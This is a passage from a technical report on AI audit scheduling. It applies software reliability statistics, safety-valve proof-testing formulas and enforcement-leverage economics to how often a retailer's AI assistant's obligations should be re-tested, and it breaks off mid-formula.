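For the most serious failures, the acceptable rate may be so low that no practical sample could confirm that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about aircraft software, for which a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

They suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that an observer starts with no view about that rate, treating all values as equally likely. After a failure-free time t₀, the probability of surviving a further time t is

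t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand. The observer would need to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, before there was an even chance of another billion. By the equivalent calculation for separate cases, after 250 clean conversations there is about an even chance of a breach in the next 250, which the retailer's customers get through in 36 minutes.

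Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe before testing. Suppose the goal is a 50% chance that a system survives a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand hours. One set of beliefs that meets this goal gives a 46% chance before the test. The test raises that to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from what the observer already believed.

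Finding and fixing faults also has limits. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure, a less than fourfold improvement that required a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time. Testing finds frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. This is a good reason to give a re-test triggered by a breach more cases than the test that found the breach.

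The argument concerns conventional software, but it depends only on a stable failure rate and cases that resemble real use, so it also applies to a language model as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. After an update that might affect the obligation, t₀ resets to zero unless the auditor can justify counting the earlier record.

Many of the retailer's obligations are far less demanding than an aircraft's. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on printed card numbers is easy to test if a program does the grading. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They add that faster computers had made very large tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the testing equipment, including the part that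 judges each output, could be trusted. Similarly, an auditor who replaces human graders with an AI grader can test more cases but has more reason to worry about test sensitivity. Some newer methods also try to forecast failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure.

### When earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests

An auditor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and good evidence can replace some tests. Bayesian methods use this evidence by combining test results with a prior, a set of probabilities that the auditor assigns to the possible failure rates before testing. But few auditors could justify a probability for every possible rate.

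Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then calculates the result from the least favourable prior that fits this statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) uses this approach to find the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that is consistent with an assessor's beliefs.

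Prior confidence in a system can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Under the rule of three, it takes about 300 million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million runs. In an example from Salako and colleagues, 75.5 million runs are enough because the assessor is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10 billion.

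In the same calculation for the retailer, an auditor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 needs 755 conversations, instead of 2,995, to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. An auditor who starts with 50% confidence still needs 2,973. One who starts with 95% needs none, because they already have the confidence the test is meant to provide. This prior confidence has to come from evidence outside the test, and such evidence is usually limited for a language model.

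When a system changes, the assessor also has to decide whether clean results from the old version still count. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts earlier operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues think this discards useful information, since small changes rarely damage reliability badly. They would give the old record some weight if the assessor has reason to believe the new version is no worse.

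The weight given to the old system's record should depend on how confident the assessor is that the new system is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with a standard calculation that ignores the old system. In one example, the old system fails about once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Supporting a claim that the new system fails about once in 9,000 uses then takes 100,000 failure-free runs, compared with 40,394 in the standard calculation. With complete confidence, a stricter claim of about 1 in 38,000 takes 100,000 runs instead of 175,000. The comparison is loose because the paper's method limits the expected failure rate, while the standard one gives a 99% confidence limit. Still, 90% confidence that a change did no harm may not reduce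 the testing needed.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's record as the prior for the new version gives results that are too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be better. An improvement might turn a system that fails often enough for testing to catch quickly into one that fails just rarely enough to pass. For example, a repair to the retailer's assistant could reduce exposed orders from one conversation in 50 to one in 2,000, and a re-test with 250 conversations would probably find none.

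A longer earlier record does not always help either. In a self-driving car example from Salako and colleagues, more fatality-free miles in a first city reduce the number needed in a second up to a point, then increase it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a car that is superb in one city and inadequate in the other. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find that combination absurd, but the assessor still needs evidence to exclude it.

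A "no worse" claim is strongest when the change can only remove failures. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, so that the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed. The retailer could add a separate program that blocks any reply containing an order number from another account. Its auditor could then reasonably keep January's result on exposed orders, with a small doubt about whether the program had caused a new fault. There is no such guarantee with a new model from the supplier, which may fail in conversations that the old one handled well, even if it fails less often overall.

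The conditions of use can also change. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new rocket would be no harder on it. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a famous case of that belief being wrong. If the retailer starts serving customers in another country, its auditor would need evidence that conversations with those customers are no more difficult for the assistant before giving January's passes any weight there.

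## What happens over time to obligations that are not re-tested

A pass that an auditor carries forward becomes less reliable with time, because the system may have started breaching the obligation since the last test. Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries have the same problem with emergency shutdown valves, and have modelled it for decades. A full test of a valve often requires stopping production, so between full tests they rely on quicker tests that detect only some kinds of failure.

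### Hidden failures in shutdown valves

A shutdown valve normally stands open and has to close in an emergency. If it sticks open, the plant runs as usual and nobody notices until the valve needs to close. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. The probability that one has occurred rises until a test reveals it, according to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, a guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive.

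Engineers run periodic proof tests to find and repair these failures. In a full stroke test, they close the valve completely. In an example from *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017), one full test costs about £137,500, nearly all of it from eight hours of lost production.

In a partial stroke test, engineers avoid a shutdown by moving the valve only part of the way, typically 5% to 20% of its travel. This reveals a valve that is stuck, but not one that would stop short of closing or leak once closed. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) defines a partial test as one that detects some failures and leaves the others latent.

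A test can also miss failures because of poor conditions or careless work. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, call such a test "imperfect" and use "partial" for a test deliberately limited in scope. In an audit, trigger coverage measures the loss from partial testing, and test sensitivity the loss from imperfect testing.

### The partial-test formula

Suppose a valve works at the start and fails at a constant rate of r per year. The probability that it has failed after u years is 1 − e^(−ru), which is close to ru when ru is small. If engineers test it every T years, this probability rises almost linearly from zero just after one test to rT just before the next, so its average is rT/2. On average, a failure begins halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval.

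Now suppose engineers also carry out a partial test every t years, and that it can reveal a share c of failures. Those failures stay hidden for t/2 on average, and the rest for T/2. The average unavailability, which is the share of time the valve would not work, is

c·r·t/2 + (1 − c)·r·T/2.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to a valve with the following failure rates, which HSE warns are illustrative and not for use.

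| Failure mode | Failures per year | Does a partial stroke test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve doesn't close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

The total is 0.016 failures a year. With only a full test every four years, the average unavailability is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032, so the valve would not work about 3% of the time. Adding quarterly partial tests reduces this to about 0.015. Failures that the partial test cannot reveal contribute 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.014 of that, so the average cannot fall below 0.014 however often engineers run the partial test. Six-sevenths of this 0.014 comes from the "other unknown failures".

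In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe two ways companies use partial tests. Some keep the same schedule of full tests and add partial ones, which makes the plant safer. Others use the added safety to justify less frequent full tests, which saves money. With HSE's figures, an operator content with the original 0.032 could wait nearly nine years between full tests instead of four. An auditor who replaces yearly full audits with partial re-testing is also trying to save money by running fewer full tests.

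### The same calculation for an audit

If each of the 100 obligations on the retailer's original list has an onset rate of 0.04 per year, about four new breaches begin every year. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

With a yearly full audit, the average number of obligations in undetected breach is 100 × 0.04 × 1/2 = 2.0. Each breach goes undetected for six months on average and a year at most.

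Suppose the auditor instead re-tests 20 changed obligations every quarter and carries out a full audit every four years. This costs about the same, at 105 obligation tests a year rather than 100. If trigger coverage is 0.7, the average number in undetected breach is

100 × (0.7 × 0.04 × 0.25/2 + 0.3 × 0.04 × 4/2) = 2.75.

The partial scheme finds seven in ten breaches after about six weeks on average, much sooner than the yearly audit does. The other three in ten last two years on average, and some last almost four. If the assistant exposes five orders a day, a six-week breach affects about 230 customers and a two-year breach about 3,650.

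The two schemes leave the same number of breaches undetected when trigger coverage is 0.8. In general, the break-even coverage is (T − F)/(T − t), where F is the interval between audits in the full scheme. Here, that gives (4 − 1)/(4 − 0.25) = 0.8. The onset rate cancels out, so an auditor can calculate the break-even coverage without knowing how often breaches begin.

The auditor could also spread the yearly audit over the year by testing 25 obligations each quarter in a fixed order. This also takes 100 tests a year and leaves 2.0 obligations in undetected breach, so a trigger is worth using only if it does better than this fixed schedule.

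The valve formula may understate how well change triggers work. A partial stroke test misses the same failure modes every time, whereas a change trigger can select different obligations each quarter. If the June edit breaks an obligation that the auditor doesn't connect with it, an unrelated edit in October may lead the auditor to test that obligation anyway. If each missed breach had a 10% chance of being found this way at every later quarterly round, the average would fall from 2.75 to about 2.0, the same as for the yearly audit. But if the retailer keeps editing the same few texts, that chance is close to zero.

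### When there is never a full audit

Without a full audit, the schedule does not limit how long missed breaches last. Green and Bell show the effect for a component tested once a year. If the test reveals every failure, average unavailability stays the same however long the component is in service. Compared with that level, the average over ten years is 1.9 times as high if the test reveals 90% of failures, and 5.5 times as high if it reveals half.

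In the audit example, about 1.2 of the four new breaches each year fall outside the trigger. Without the audit every four years, nearly five of these breaches would build up in four years and about 11 in ten. Each quarterly report could still be accurate about the 20 obligations it covered.

Rausand and Lundteigen note that failures that proof tests don't reveal can stay hidden for the whole life of a system, unless engineers fully renew it or a real emergency exposes them. HSE says a proof test aims to find a failure before an emergency exposes it. Emergencies should therefore be much rarer than tests. With partial testing, they should be much rarer than even the least frequent test, which takes place every four years in HSE's example.

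No audit schedule could meet that condition for the retailer's assistant, which handles 10,000 conversations a day. Customers will usually encounter a breach long before the auditor does, so the audit mainly limits how long the harm continues. Complaints may expose a breach sooner if customers notice it, as with a refused refund, but a customer whose order the assistant showed to a stranger may never find out.

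### What change triggers can cover

A change trigger catches a new breach only if a recorded change caused it and the auditor traced the change to the right obligation. If recorded changes cause 85% of breaches, the auditor would have to trace the change correctly for 82% of those breaches to reach a coverage of 0.7, and for 94% to reach the break-even of 0.8. If recorded changes cause only 75% of breaches, even perfect tracing would fall short of break-even. Experiments, unlike the formula, can test how well a change predicts where failures will appear.

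Some breaches begin without any change to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that after deployment the data may shift, users may adapt to the system's outputs, and people may find new uses for it. If customers start asking the retailer's assistant for medical advice about products, the assistant could breach an obligation that it had met when nobody asked, and nothing would appear in the retailer's change log.

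Small changes can also add up without triggering a re-test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of AI models that companies use internally while continuing to train them and give them new tools. A company that judges each change immaterial may never reassess the model. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the current system with the version that last passed, instead of with last month's version.

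### When a past breach predicts another

A breach trigger relies on previously breached obligations being more likely to be breached again. This is true only if obligations differ in their onset rates and repairs do not remove the difference. If all 100 obligations had the same 4% chance of a new breach each year, a repaired obligation would be no more likely to be breached than any other.

Suppose instead that ten of them are fragile, with a 22% chance of a new breach each year, and the other 90 are sturdy, with a 2% chance. The average is still 4%. After a breach, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the obligation is a fragile one:

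(0.10 × 0.22) / (0.10 × 0.22 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.55.

The chance of another breach next year is then 0.55 × 22% + 0.45 × 2%, or about 13%. That is more than three times the average, so this obligation is worth re-testing.

But the breach trigger still misses most breaches. About four obligations fail in a typical year, and they account for only 13% of the next year's breaches. The 96 obligations that did not fail account for the rest. The trigger would catch more if it also counted breaches from earlier years. After ten yearly full audits, about 26 obligations would have at least one breach on record, and they would account for about 59% of new breaches.

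The auditor can build a full record of breaches only by testing every obligation. If the auditor tests only obligations with a recorded breach, an obligation that nobody has tested stays untested unless a complaint or an incident reveals a breach. Without a test, the auditor also has no new evidence for updating with Bayes' rule, and so should not treat the absence of a recorded breach as a sign that the system is meeting the obligation.

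Adding a breach trigger to a change trigger increases coverage, though perhaps only slightly. If the change trigger covers 70% of new breaches and the breach trigger independently covers 13%, together they cover 74%. Re-testing last year's four breached obligations every quarter brings the total to 121 tests a year and still leaves about 2.5 obligations in undetected breach. The gain could be smaller, because changes may well tend to break the fragile obligations, and the change trigger would then select many of them anyway.

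A breach trigger is easier to justify for checking whether a repair worked. Owotogbe and colleagues say auditors should re-test a problem after corrective action. If one repair in five fails, a re-test has a 20% chance of finding the old breach still present, nearly as high as a fragile obligation's chance of a new breach in a whole year. They also call for reassessment both at planned intervals and when triggered by failures or important changes.

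### Adding obligations by chance

An auditor who cannot run a full audit can still re-test a few obligations in every round that the trigger does not select. For example, if the trigger leaves out the same 80 obligations every quarter, the auditor could add five of them each time.

If the auditor rotates through the 80 in a fixed order, each one is tested every 16 quarters, or four years, and a breach among them lasts two years on average. At a trigger coverage of 0.7, the average number in undetected breach is again 2.75, the same as with a full audit every four years. The rotation in effect spreads that full audit over the four years. Including the 20 triggered obligations, it requires 100 tests a year.

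If the auditor instead draws five of the 80 at random each quarter, regardless of earlier draws, the average delay nearly doubles, to about 3.9 years. Some obligations are drawn twice within a short time, while others wait far longer than four years. A given obligation has a 36% chance of not being drawn in four years and a 13% chance in eight. In the long run, about 5.0 obligations would be in undetected breach.

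Both cases have the same number of tests, but random draws space them unevenly, and more breaches begin in a long gap than in a short one. *Probability of failure on demand of safety systems* treats the spacing of partial tests as part of a test policy, along with their number and how much each can detect.

The drawback of rotation is that the retailer can predict it. Once the auditor has tested the ban on showing customers each other's orders, the retailer knows the next test is four years away. The effect depends on whether audited parties adjust their behavior to the schedule, which researchers can explore with simulations.

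Reshuffling the order at the start of every four-year cycle is a reasonable compromise. The average delay rises only from 2.0 to about 2.3 years, and the retailer cannot tell when in the next cycle a test will come. But an obligation tested at the start of one cycle and the end of the next would go almost eight years between tests. The retailer would also know that an obligation already tested in a cycle will not be tested again until that cycle ends.

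Evidence about trigger coverage from these extra tests accumulates slowly. In ten years of the rotating scheme, the auditor would find about 40 breaches, about 28 of them from the trigger. This would put coverage at 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the auditor still could not rule out that coverage had reached the break-even of 80%.

### How engineers estimate coverage

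Rausand and Lundteigen describe a six-step method for assessing partial valve tests that combines failure records with expert judgement. Engineers first study how the partial test works in the plant and how the test equipment could fail. They then score how far they can trust the test's results, using a checklist with questions such as whether the test has clear success criteria. In one example, the score is 0.89.

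Next, they list the ways the valve can fail and estimate each one's share of all dangerous failures and how much of it the partial test would reveal. In the example, the test reveals all cases where the valve won't start moving (32% of dangerous failures) or is slow to start (16%). It reveals 70% of the cases where the valve starts normally but takes too long to close (24%), and none of the others. The revealed shares add up to 65%, and multiplying by 0.89 gives a coverage of about 58%.

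An auditor could do something similar by listing the ways breaches begin, such as edits to instructions, supplier updates and changes in what customers ask. For each, the auditor would estimate its share of breaches and the chance that the trigger would select the right obligation. The valve engineers can take the shares partly from OREDA, a database of equipment failures, but an auditor would probably have to guess most of the shares because the retailer's record might contain only a few breaches a year.

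Even with those databases, estimates of coverage vary widely. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, found published figures from 35% to 90% for the same kind of full stroke test. Some of the difference comes from whether the estimate assumed the valve must also seal tightly. Kriescher says the spread can change calculated unavailability by almost a factor of ten.

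Kriescher then used maintenance records for 387 valves, covering about 54 million operating hours, and obtained 81% to 87% for the full test. These records are better evidence than opinion, but the estimate assumes that the test always reveals a valve that fails to close or closes late. Kriescher had trouble getting more data because companies consider their failure records commercially sensitive.

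The estimation method mattered more for partial tests than for full ones. Kriescher compared a standard engineering analysis with a newer method designed to handle vague expert judgement, and their results differed by up to 3% for full tests but up to 22% for partial ones. In some cases the newer method rated a partial test almost as highly as a full one, which Kriescher considers too optimistic. An operator who believed that result could wrongly conclude that full tests can be done less often.

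Rausand and Lundteigen warn that even a perfect formula cannot make up for an unrealistic coverage value. In the audit example, quarterly re-tests with a full audit every four years leave 1.25 obligations in undetected breach if coverage is 90%, but 5.4 if it is 35%. The yearly full audit leaves 2.0 regardless of the trigger coverage, so an auditor with little idea of the coverage has good reason to prefer the yearly audit.

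### Where AI systems break the assumptions

The formula assumes that failures begin independently at a small, constant rate, and that tests and repairs are perfect. Rausand and Lundteigen say the assumptions about tests and repairs are unrealistic, but sometimes realistic enough. AI systems violate all of these assumptions to some degree, though this does not always change the comparison between schemes.

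The approximation works well only if few obligations fail between tests. If each obligation had an onset rate of one per year and were tested every four years, the formula would give an average unavailability of 2, but a share of time cannot exceed 1. The exact calculation gives 75%. At such high rates, the auditor should test much more often, regardless of what triggers the tests.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence about an AI system often loses its value in jumps instead of at a steady pace. A supplier's update might cause more breaches in a day than occurred in the whole previous year. This favours re-testing whenever the system changes, provided the auditor hears of the update, because a test straight afterwards could find most of the new breaches within days. If the supplier updates the model without notice just after a yearly audit, the breaches could continue for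 almost a year.

Many obligations can fail together because they depend on the same model. Valve engineers have a similar concern about common-cause failures, where one fault disables several components at once. *Reliability of safety-instrumented systems subject to partial testing and common-cause failures*, by Jin and Rausand, includes these failures in its formulas for partial testing.

Breaches that begin together make the random component of an audit more useful, although they do not change the average number undetected if the same number begin over the long run. If ten of the 80 obligations outside the trigger fail together, a random draw of five has about a 50% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 6% for a single breach. This helps only if the auditor responds to that discovery with a full audit, which can find the other nine, instead of just repairing the one breach.

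Kriescher asked four specialists to estimate how often human error would spoil a valve test. Their estimates averaged about 1.4% under good conditions and 35% with a poorly written procedure, a badly trained tester and an unfavourable environment. If an audit test missed 35% of breaches at random, the yearly full audit would leave 4.2 obligations in undetected breach and the partial scheme 5.7. Both numbers are roughly double those for perfect tests, and the break-even coverage stays at 0.8, because each missed breach stays undetected until the next test under either scheme.

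Misses are more damaging when they have the same cause as the breach. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a cheap automated check that relies on the same tool as the work it checks. When the tool degrades, the check gets worse too, while a more expensive independent reviewer is unaffected. As degradation becomes more likely, the cheap check can stop being worth running. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, not from deployed systems.

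The retailer could have this problem if an AI grader runs on the same supplier's model as the assistant. One update might cause the assistant to reveal orders and also make the grader less likely to recognise the failure. Testing more often with the same grader would add little, and a full audit with it would have the same weakness.

The formula assumes perfect repair, meaning that a repaired valve is as good as new and the repair takes no time. If every repair took three months, one more of the 100 obligations would be in breach on average under either scheme, though the auditor would know about it. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the auditor should treat it as a change and test any other obligations it might affect.

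### Choosing the interval

If an auditor knows the onset rate, the same mathematics can suggest how often to test. Suppose that testing one obligation costs k, and that an undetected breach of it does harm worth h per year. With a test every T years, the yearly cost is k/T for testing plus h·r·T/2 for the harm. The total is lowest when

T = √(2k / (h·r)).

If a test costs £500, a breach does £50,000 of harm a year, and breaches begin at a rate of 0.04 a year, the best interval between tests is about eight and a half months. If breaches began four times as often, the best interval would be half as long. A serious obligation may therefore deserve frequent tests even if it rarely fails, which is a reason to test it on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a trigger.

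For an AI system, the onset rate is hard to measure. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates something close to it, the gradual drift in the overall reliability of one firm's deployed agent, from 14 batches of evaluations run about two weeks apart. It does not measure breaches of individual obligations. After about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer have known whether the agent's reliability had changed by as much as it did with the biggest update.

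On that estimate, quarterly testing would be too infrequent for this agent. But 14 batches are few for measuring drift, and the 95% interval runs from one week to 21 weeks. If the true figure is near the upper end, the firm could wait longer than a quarter and still notice such a change.

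## Models and simulations of fixed, random and breach-triggered audits

The valve formulas assume that failures begin at the same rate regardless of how engineers schedule tests. That is reasonable for valves, but a company may take more care to meet an obligation when it expects a test. Economists have modelled this response in tax collection and pollution control, where inspectors often concentrate on people or firms they have recently caught breaking the rules. These models are the closest theoretical counterpart to breach-triggered re-tests.

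### Using past violations to decide whom to inspect

Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) sets out a scheme with three groups of taxpayers, here called ordinary, probationary and permanently audited. Inspectors audit a sizeable share of the ordinary group and put anyone they catch evading on probation, where audits are rare. If they audit someone on probation and find an honest return, that person goes back to the ordinary group. Anyone they catch evading while on probation faces an audit every year for life. In theory, the scheme can reduce evasion to any level, however small, within a fixed budget.

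It works because ordinary taxpayers evade, get caught and then stay honest on probation for a long time. If inspectors audit half of the ordinary group and 2% of those on probation each year, then in the long run about 96% of taxpayers are on probation, about 4% evade, and inspectors audit only about 4% of all taxpayers a year. But a taxpayer on probation waits 50 years on average for an audit. If permanent auditing is the only deterrent, these rates deter only people who discount future income by less than 0.1% a year.

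False accusations are another weakness. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that if audits sometimes find honest people guilty, everyone eventually ends up in the permanent group. Graders of language models also raise false alarms, so an auditor who never released an obligation from intensive testing would gradually return to testing everything.

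*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) used a two-group model to explain why US firms mostly seemed to comply with pollution rules although penalties were rare and small. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) cites Harrington's figures for Connecticut, which issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221.

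Cason and Gangadharan give a numerical version of the two groups:

| | Light scrutiny | Heavy scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| If the inspector finds a violation | The firm moves to heavy scrutiny | The firm stays |
| If the inspector finds compliance | The firm stays | The firm has a 90% chance of returning to light scrutiny |

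Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 each period. Under light scrutiny the expected fine is only 10, so the firm violates until an inspector catches it. Under heavy scrutiny the expected fine is 150, still less than the cost of compliance, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would keep violating. But only a firm that complies can return to light scrutiny, with a 45% chance each period, and there it can violate again for an expected fine of 10.

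If the firm weights each period at 90% of the one before, complying under heavy scrutiny costs it about 877 in total, against 1,500 for violating forever. It would comply under heavy scrutiny even if compliance cost 350 a period. Economists call this effect leverage, because the prospect of lighter treatment adds to a fine that is too small to deter by itself. If the chance of release were 10% instead of 90%, the firm would comply only if compliance cost less than about 172 a period, so it would violate all the time.

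The firm in this example spends 69% of its time under light scrutiny, when it violates, and 31% under heavy scrutiny, when it complies. It therefore violates only when inspectors suspect it least. An auditor who re-tested only recently caught firms would find no violations, so trigger coverage would be zero. With the retailer's fragile obligations, by contrast, a past breach made another more likely. Both patterns could occur in the same audit, since some breaches are accidents that tend to recur and others come from a decision to save money.

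Harrington's mechanism applies only to breaches of the second kind. The retailer might stop paying staff to review refunds, and heavier testing could make it reconsider. The threat of re-testing can prevent a breach that nobody at the retailer knows about only by encouraging the retailer to look for breaches itself.

### How many inspections targeting saves

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that an agency can often use fewer inspections than Harrington's two-group rule requires. The agency moves firms into the heavily inspected group at random and doesn't inspect the others at all. A firm still has to pass an inspection to leave the heavily inspected group.

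Random entry can greatly reduce the number of inspections needed. With a maximum fine of 300, a compliance cost of 200 and a goal of compliance 31% of the time, Friesen's formulas give about nine inspections per 100 firms each period for random entry and about 16 for the best version of Harrington's rule. Choosing 31 firms permanently and inspecting them often enough to make them comply would take about 21. However, random entry works in a narrower range of cases, and cannot work if compliance is too expensive or the agency's compliance target is too high.

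If the goal is full compliance, Friesen finds that targeting has no advantage over inspecting every firm at the same rate. Heavy scrutiny is no threat to a firm that always complies, so the light regime must be strict enough to deter violations on its own. The retailer's most serious obligations require full compliance. The assistant should keep customers' orders private every time, not 31% of the time, so the auditor can't use the savings in these models to justify testing that ban rarely.

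### What the models assume about detection and penalties

In the basic model, an inspection always shows whether the firm is complying. *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (Harford, 1991) extends the model to inspections that can be wrong, with errors affecting both the fines and the moves between groups. Friesen says her results still hold with imperfect inspections, provided the inspections have at least some ability to distinguish compliance from violation.

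Missed violations can still shrink leverage quickly. If the inspectors in the example above miss half of all violations at random and treat those firms as compliant, the highest cost at which a firm would comply under heavy scrutiny falls from about 350 to 111, so the firm with a cost of 200 would never comply. A missed violation spares the firm a fine and may also return it to light scrutiny. Low test sensitivity causes a similar double loss in a breach-triggered audit, because a re-test that misses a failed repair also removes the reason for testing again.

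The models also depend on a penalty that increases after a violation. An auditor hired by the retailer cannot fine it. The auditor could withhold a certificate or return more often, but nobody seems to have measured whether that hurts an AI company enough to give the auditor leverage.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the two-group scheme on 114 students, who each made 61 choices to comply or violate for small amounts of money. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of release, the students violated 89% of the time under light scrutiny and 37% under heavy scrutiny, compared with the model's predictions of 100% and 0%. When the chance of release fell to 10%, violations under heavy scrutiny rose to 49%, compared with a predicted 100%. The students responded to leverage, but much less sharply than the model predicts.

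Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier laboratory experiment by Alm and colleagues in which auditors who caught someone checked either that person's earlier tax returns or the next ones. Checking earlier returns produced more compliance, because people can behave well while they expect an audit but can't change what they have already filed. Pollution inspectors can rarely measure last year's emissions, but the retailer's auditor could search old conversation logs after finding a breach, as long as the retailer has kept them.

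### Later criticism

Raymond's (1999) reply to Harrington, also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the original results depend heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs, and may not hold without them. An auditor rarely knows what it would cost a developer to meet each obligation, and these costs surely differ between developers.

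Harrington and Harford later pointed out that the scheme makes identical firms control pollution by different amounts, which wastes money. They also found that an agency can often more than recover the loss by adjusting the standard it enforces.

Harrington's puzzle of high compliance despite weak penalties has other possible explanations. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman propose that an agency tolerates violations in one area in return for compliance in another. For example, if compliance costs 15 in each of two areas and the maximum penalty is 10 in each, a firm will violate in both and pay 20. It would do better to comply in one area for 15 if the agency agreed to ignore violations in the other. High compliance under weak penalties is therefore poor evidence that inspecting past violators more often works.

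Compliance may also have been lower than the records showed. Heyes warns that agencies class a firm as compliant until they show otherwise, and cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. An AI audit that carries forward an earlier pass without re-testing also presumes compliance, so it can overstate compliance in the same way.

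In an earlier model by Heyes, firms can spend money to make their operations harder to inspect. More frequent inspections encourage this spending, while more thorough ones discourage it. If AI developers respond in the same way, an auditor with a fixed budget has some reason to prefer fewer, more thorough audits.

### A simulation of four schedules

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares audit schedules directly. It simulates a company that reports one figure about its system every six months for six years, or 12 rounds. In the rounds the auditor chooses to audit, it compares the reported figure with the true value.

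In the simplest test, the company always reports a figure 0.05 too high, as the retailer would if it claimed that its assistant settled 55% of complaints when it settled 50%. Burnat and Davidson ran each schedule 30 times, starting the random number generator from a different seed each time. They count rounds from zero, so detection at 2.0 means detection at the third report.

| Schedule | Audits in 12 rounds | Average round of first detection | Misreporting in unaudited rounds (person-rounds) |
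|---|---|---|---|
| Single audit | 1 | 5.0 | 550 |
| Periodic, every third round | 4 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Random rounds, fixed in advance | 4 | 1.3 | 400 |
| Escalation after a suspicious result | 8 | 4.0 | 200 |

Here, the person-rounds for one round equal the size of the error multiplied by the number of people the report covers. With 1,000 people and an error of 0.05, each unaudited round adds 50 person-rounds.

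The escalating auditor plans audits only for rounds 4 and 8, but audits every round after it finds a gap above 0.04. It therefore starts detecting gaps later than the periodic schedule does. It also uses eight audits, while the periodic schedule uses four. Since every audit removes 50 person-rounds, a fixed schedule of eight audits would also have left 200 person-rounds. The lower total is due to more auditing and isn't evidence that escalation uses each audit better.

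Escalation can still save effort across many obligations, because an honest company gets only the two planned audits. For an auditor tracking many such figures with no false alarms, escalation would need fewer audits than the periodic schedule if less than a third of the figures were wrong.

The comparison also changes if detection leads to a repair. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the company keeps misreporting after the auditor catches it. If it stopped as soon as it was caught, the misreporting would total 250 person-rounds under the single audit, 200 under escalation, 100 under the periodic schedule and about 65 under the random one. Escalation would then do worse than periodic auditing because it starts late, even though it had more audits available.

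The random schedule's lead over the periodic one is less meaningful than it looks. The misreporting starts in round 0, but the periodic auditor first tests in round 2. A periodic schedule that began in round 0 would have caught it immediately. Burnat and Davidson also calculate that random schedules of this kind should take 1.6 rounds on average, so part of the lead is luck in the 30 draws. Under the delay formulas, evenly spaced tests do better when failures begin at unpredictable times.

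Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose reports contained ordinary sampling error. In about 17% to 20% of runs, an auditor with four audits wrongly flagged the company at least once. A stricter threshold reduced this to 6.5% or less, but it also delayed the periodic auditor's detection from round 2.7 to round 4.2 when the misreport varied in size.

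These results all come from synthetic data about a single metric. The simulated system never receives a model update, and the auditor knows the metric's true value exactly. Unlike the firms in Harrington's model, the company has no payoffs to weigh, so the simulation can't show how a real company would respond to an audit schedule. Burnat and Davidson chose some values to set off the effects under study and did not fit them to any platform's record. Their results compare schedules under assumed behaviour and don't estimate how common that behaviour is.

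### How much evidence each audit needs

The auditor in the simulation reports a gap only if it is larger than chance could easily explain. The threshold is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

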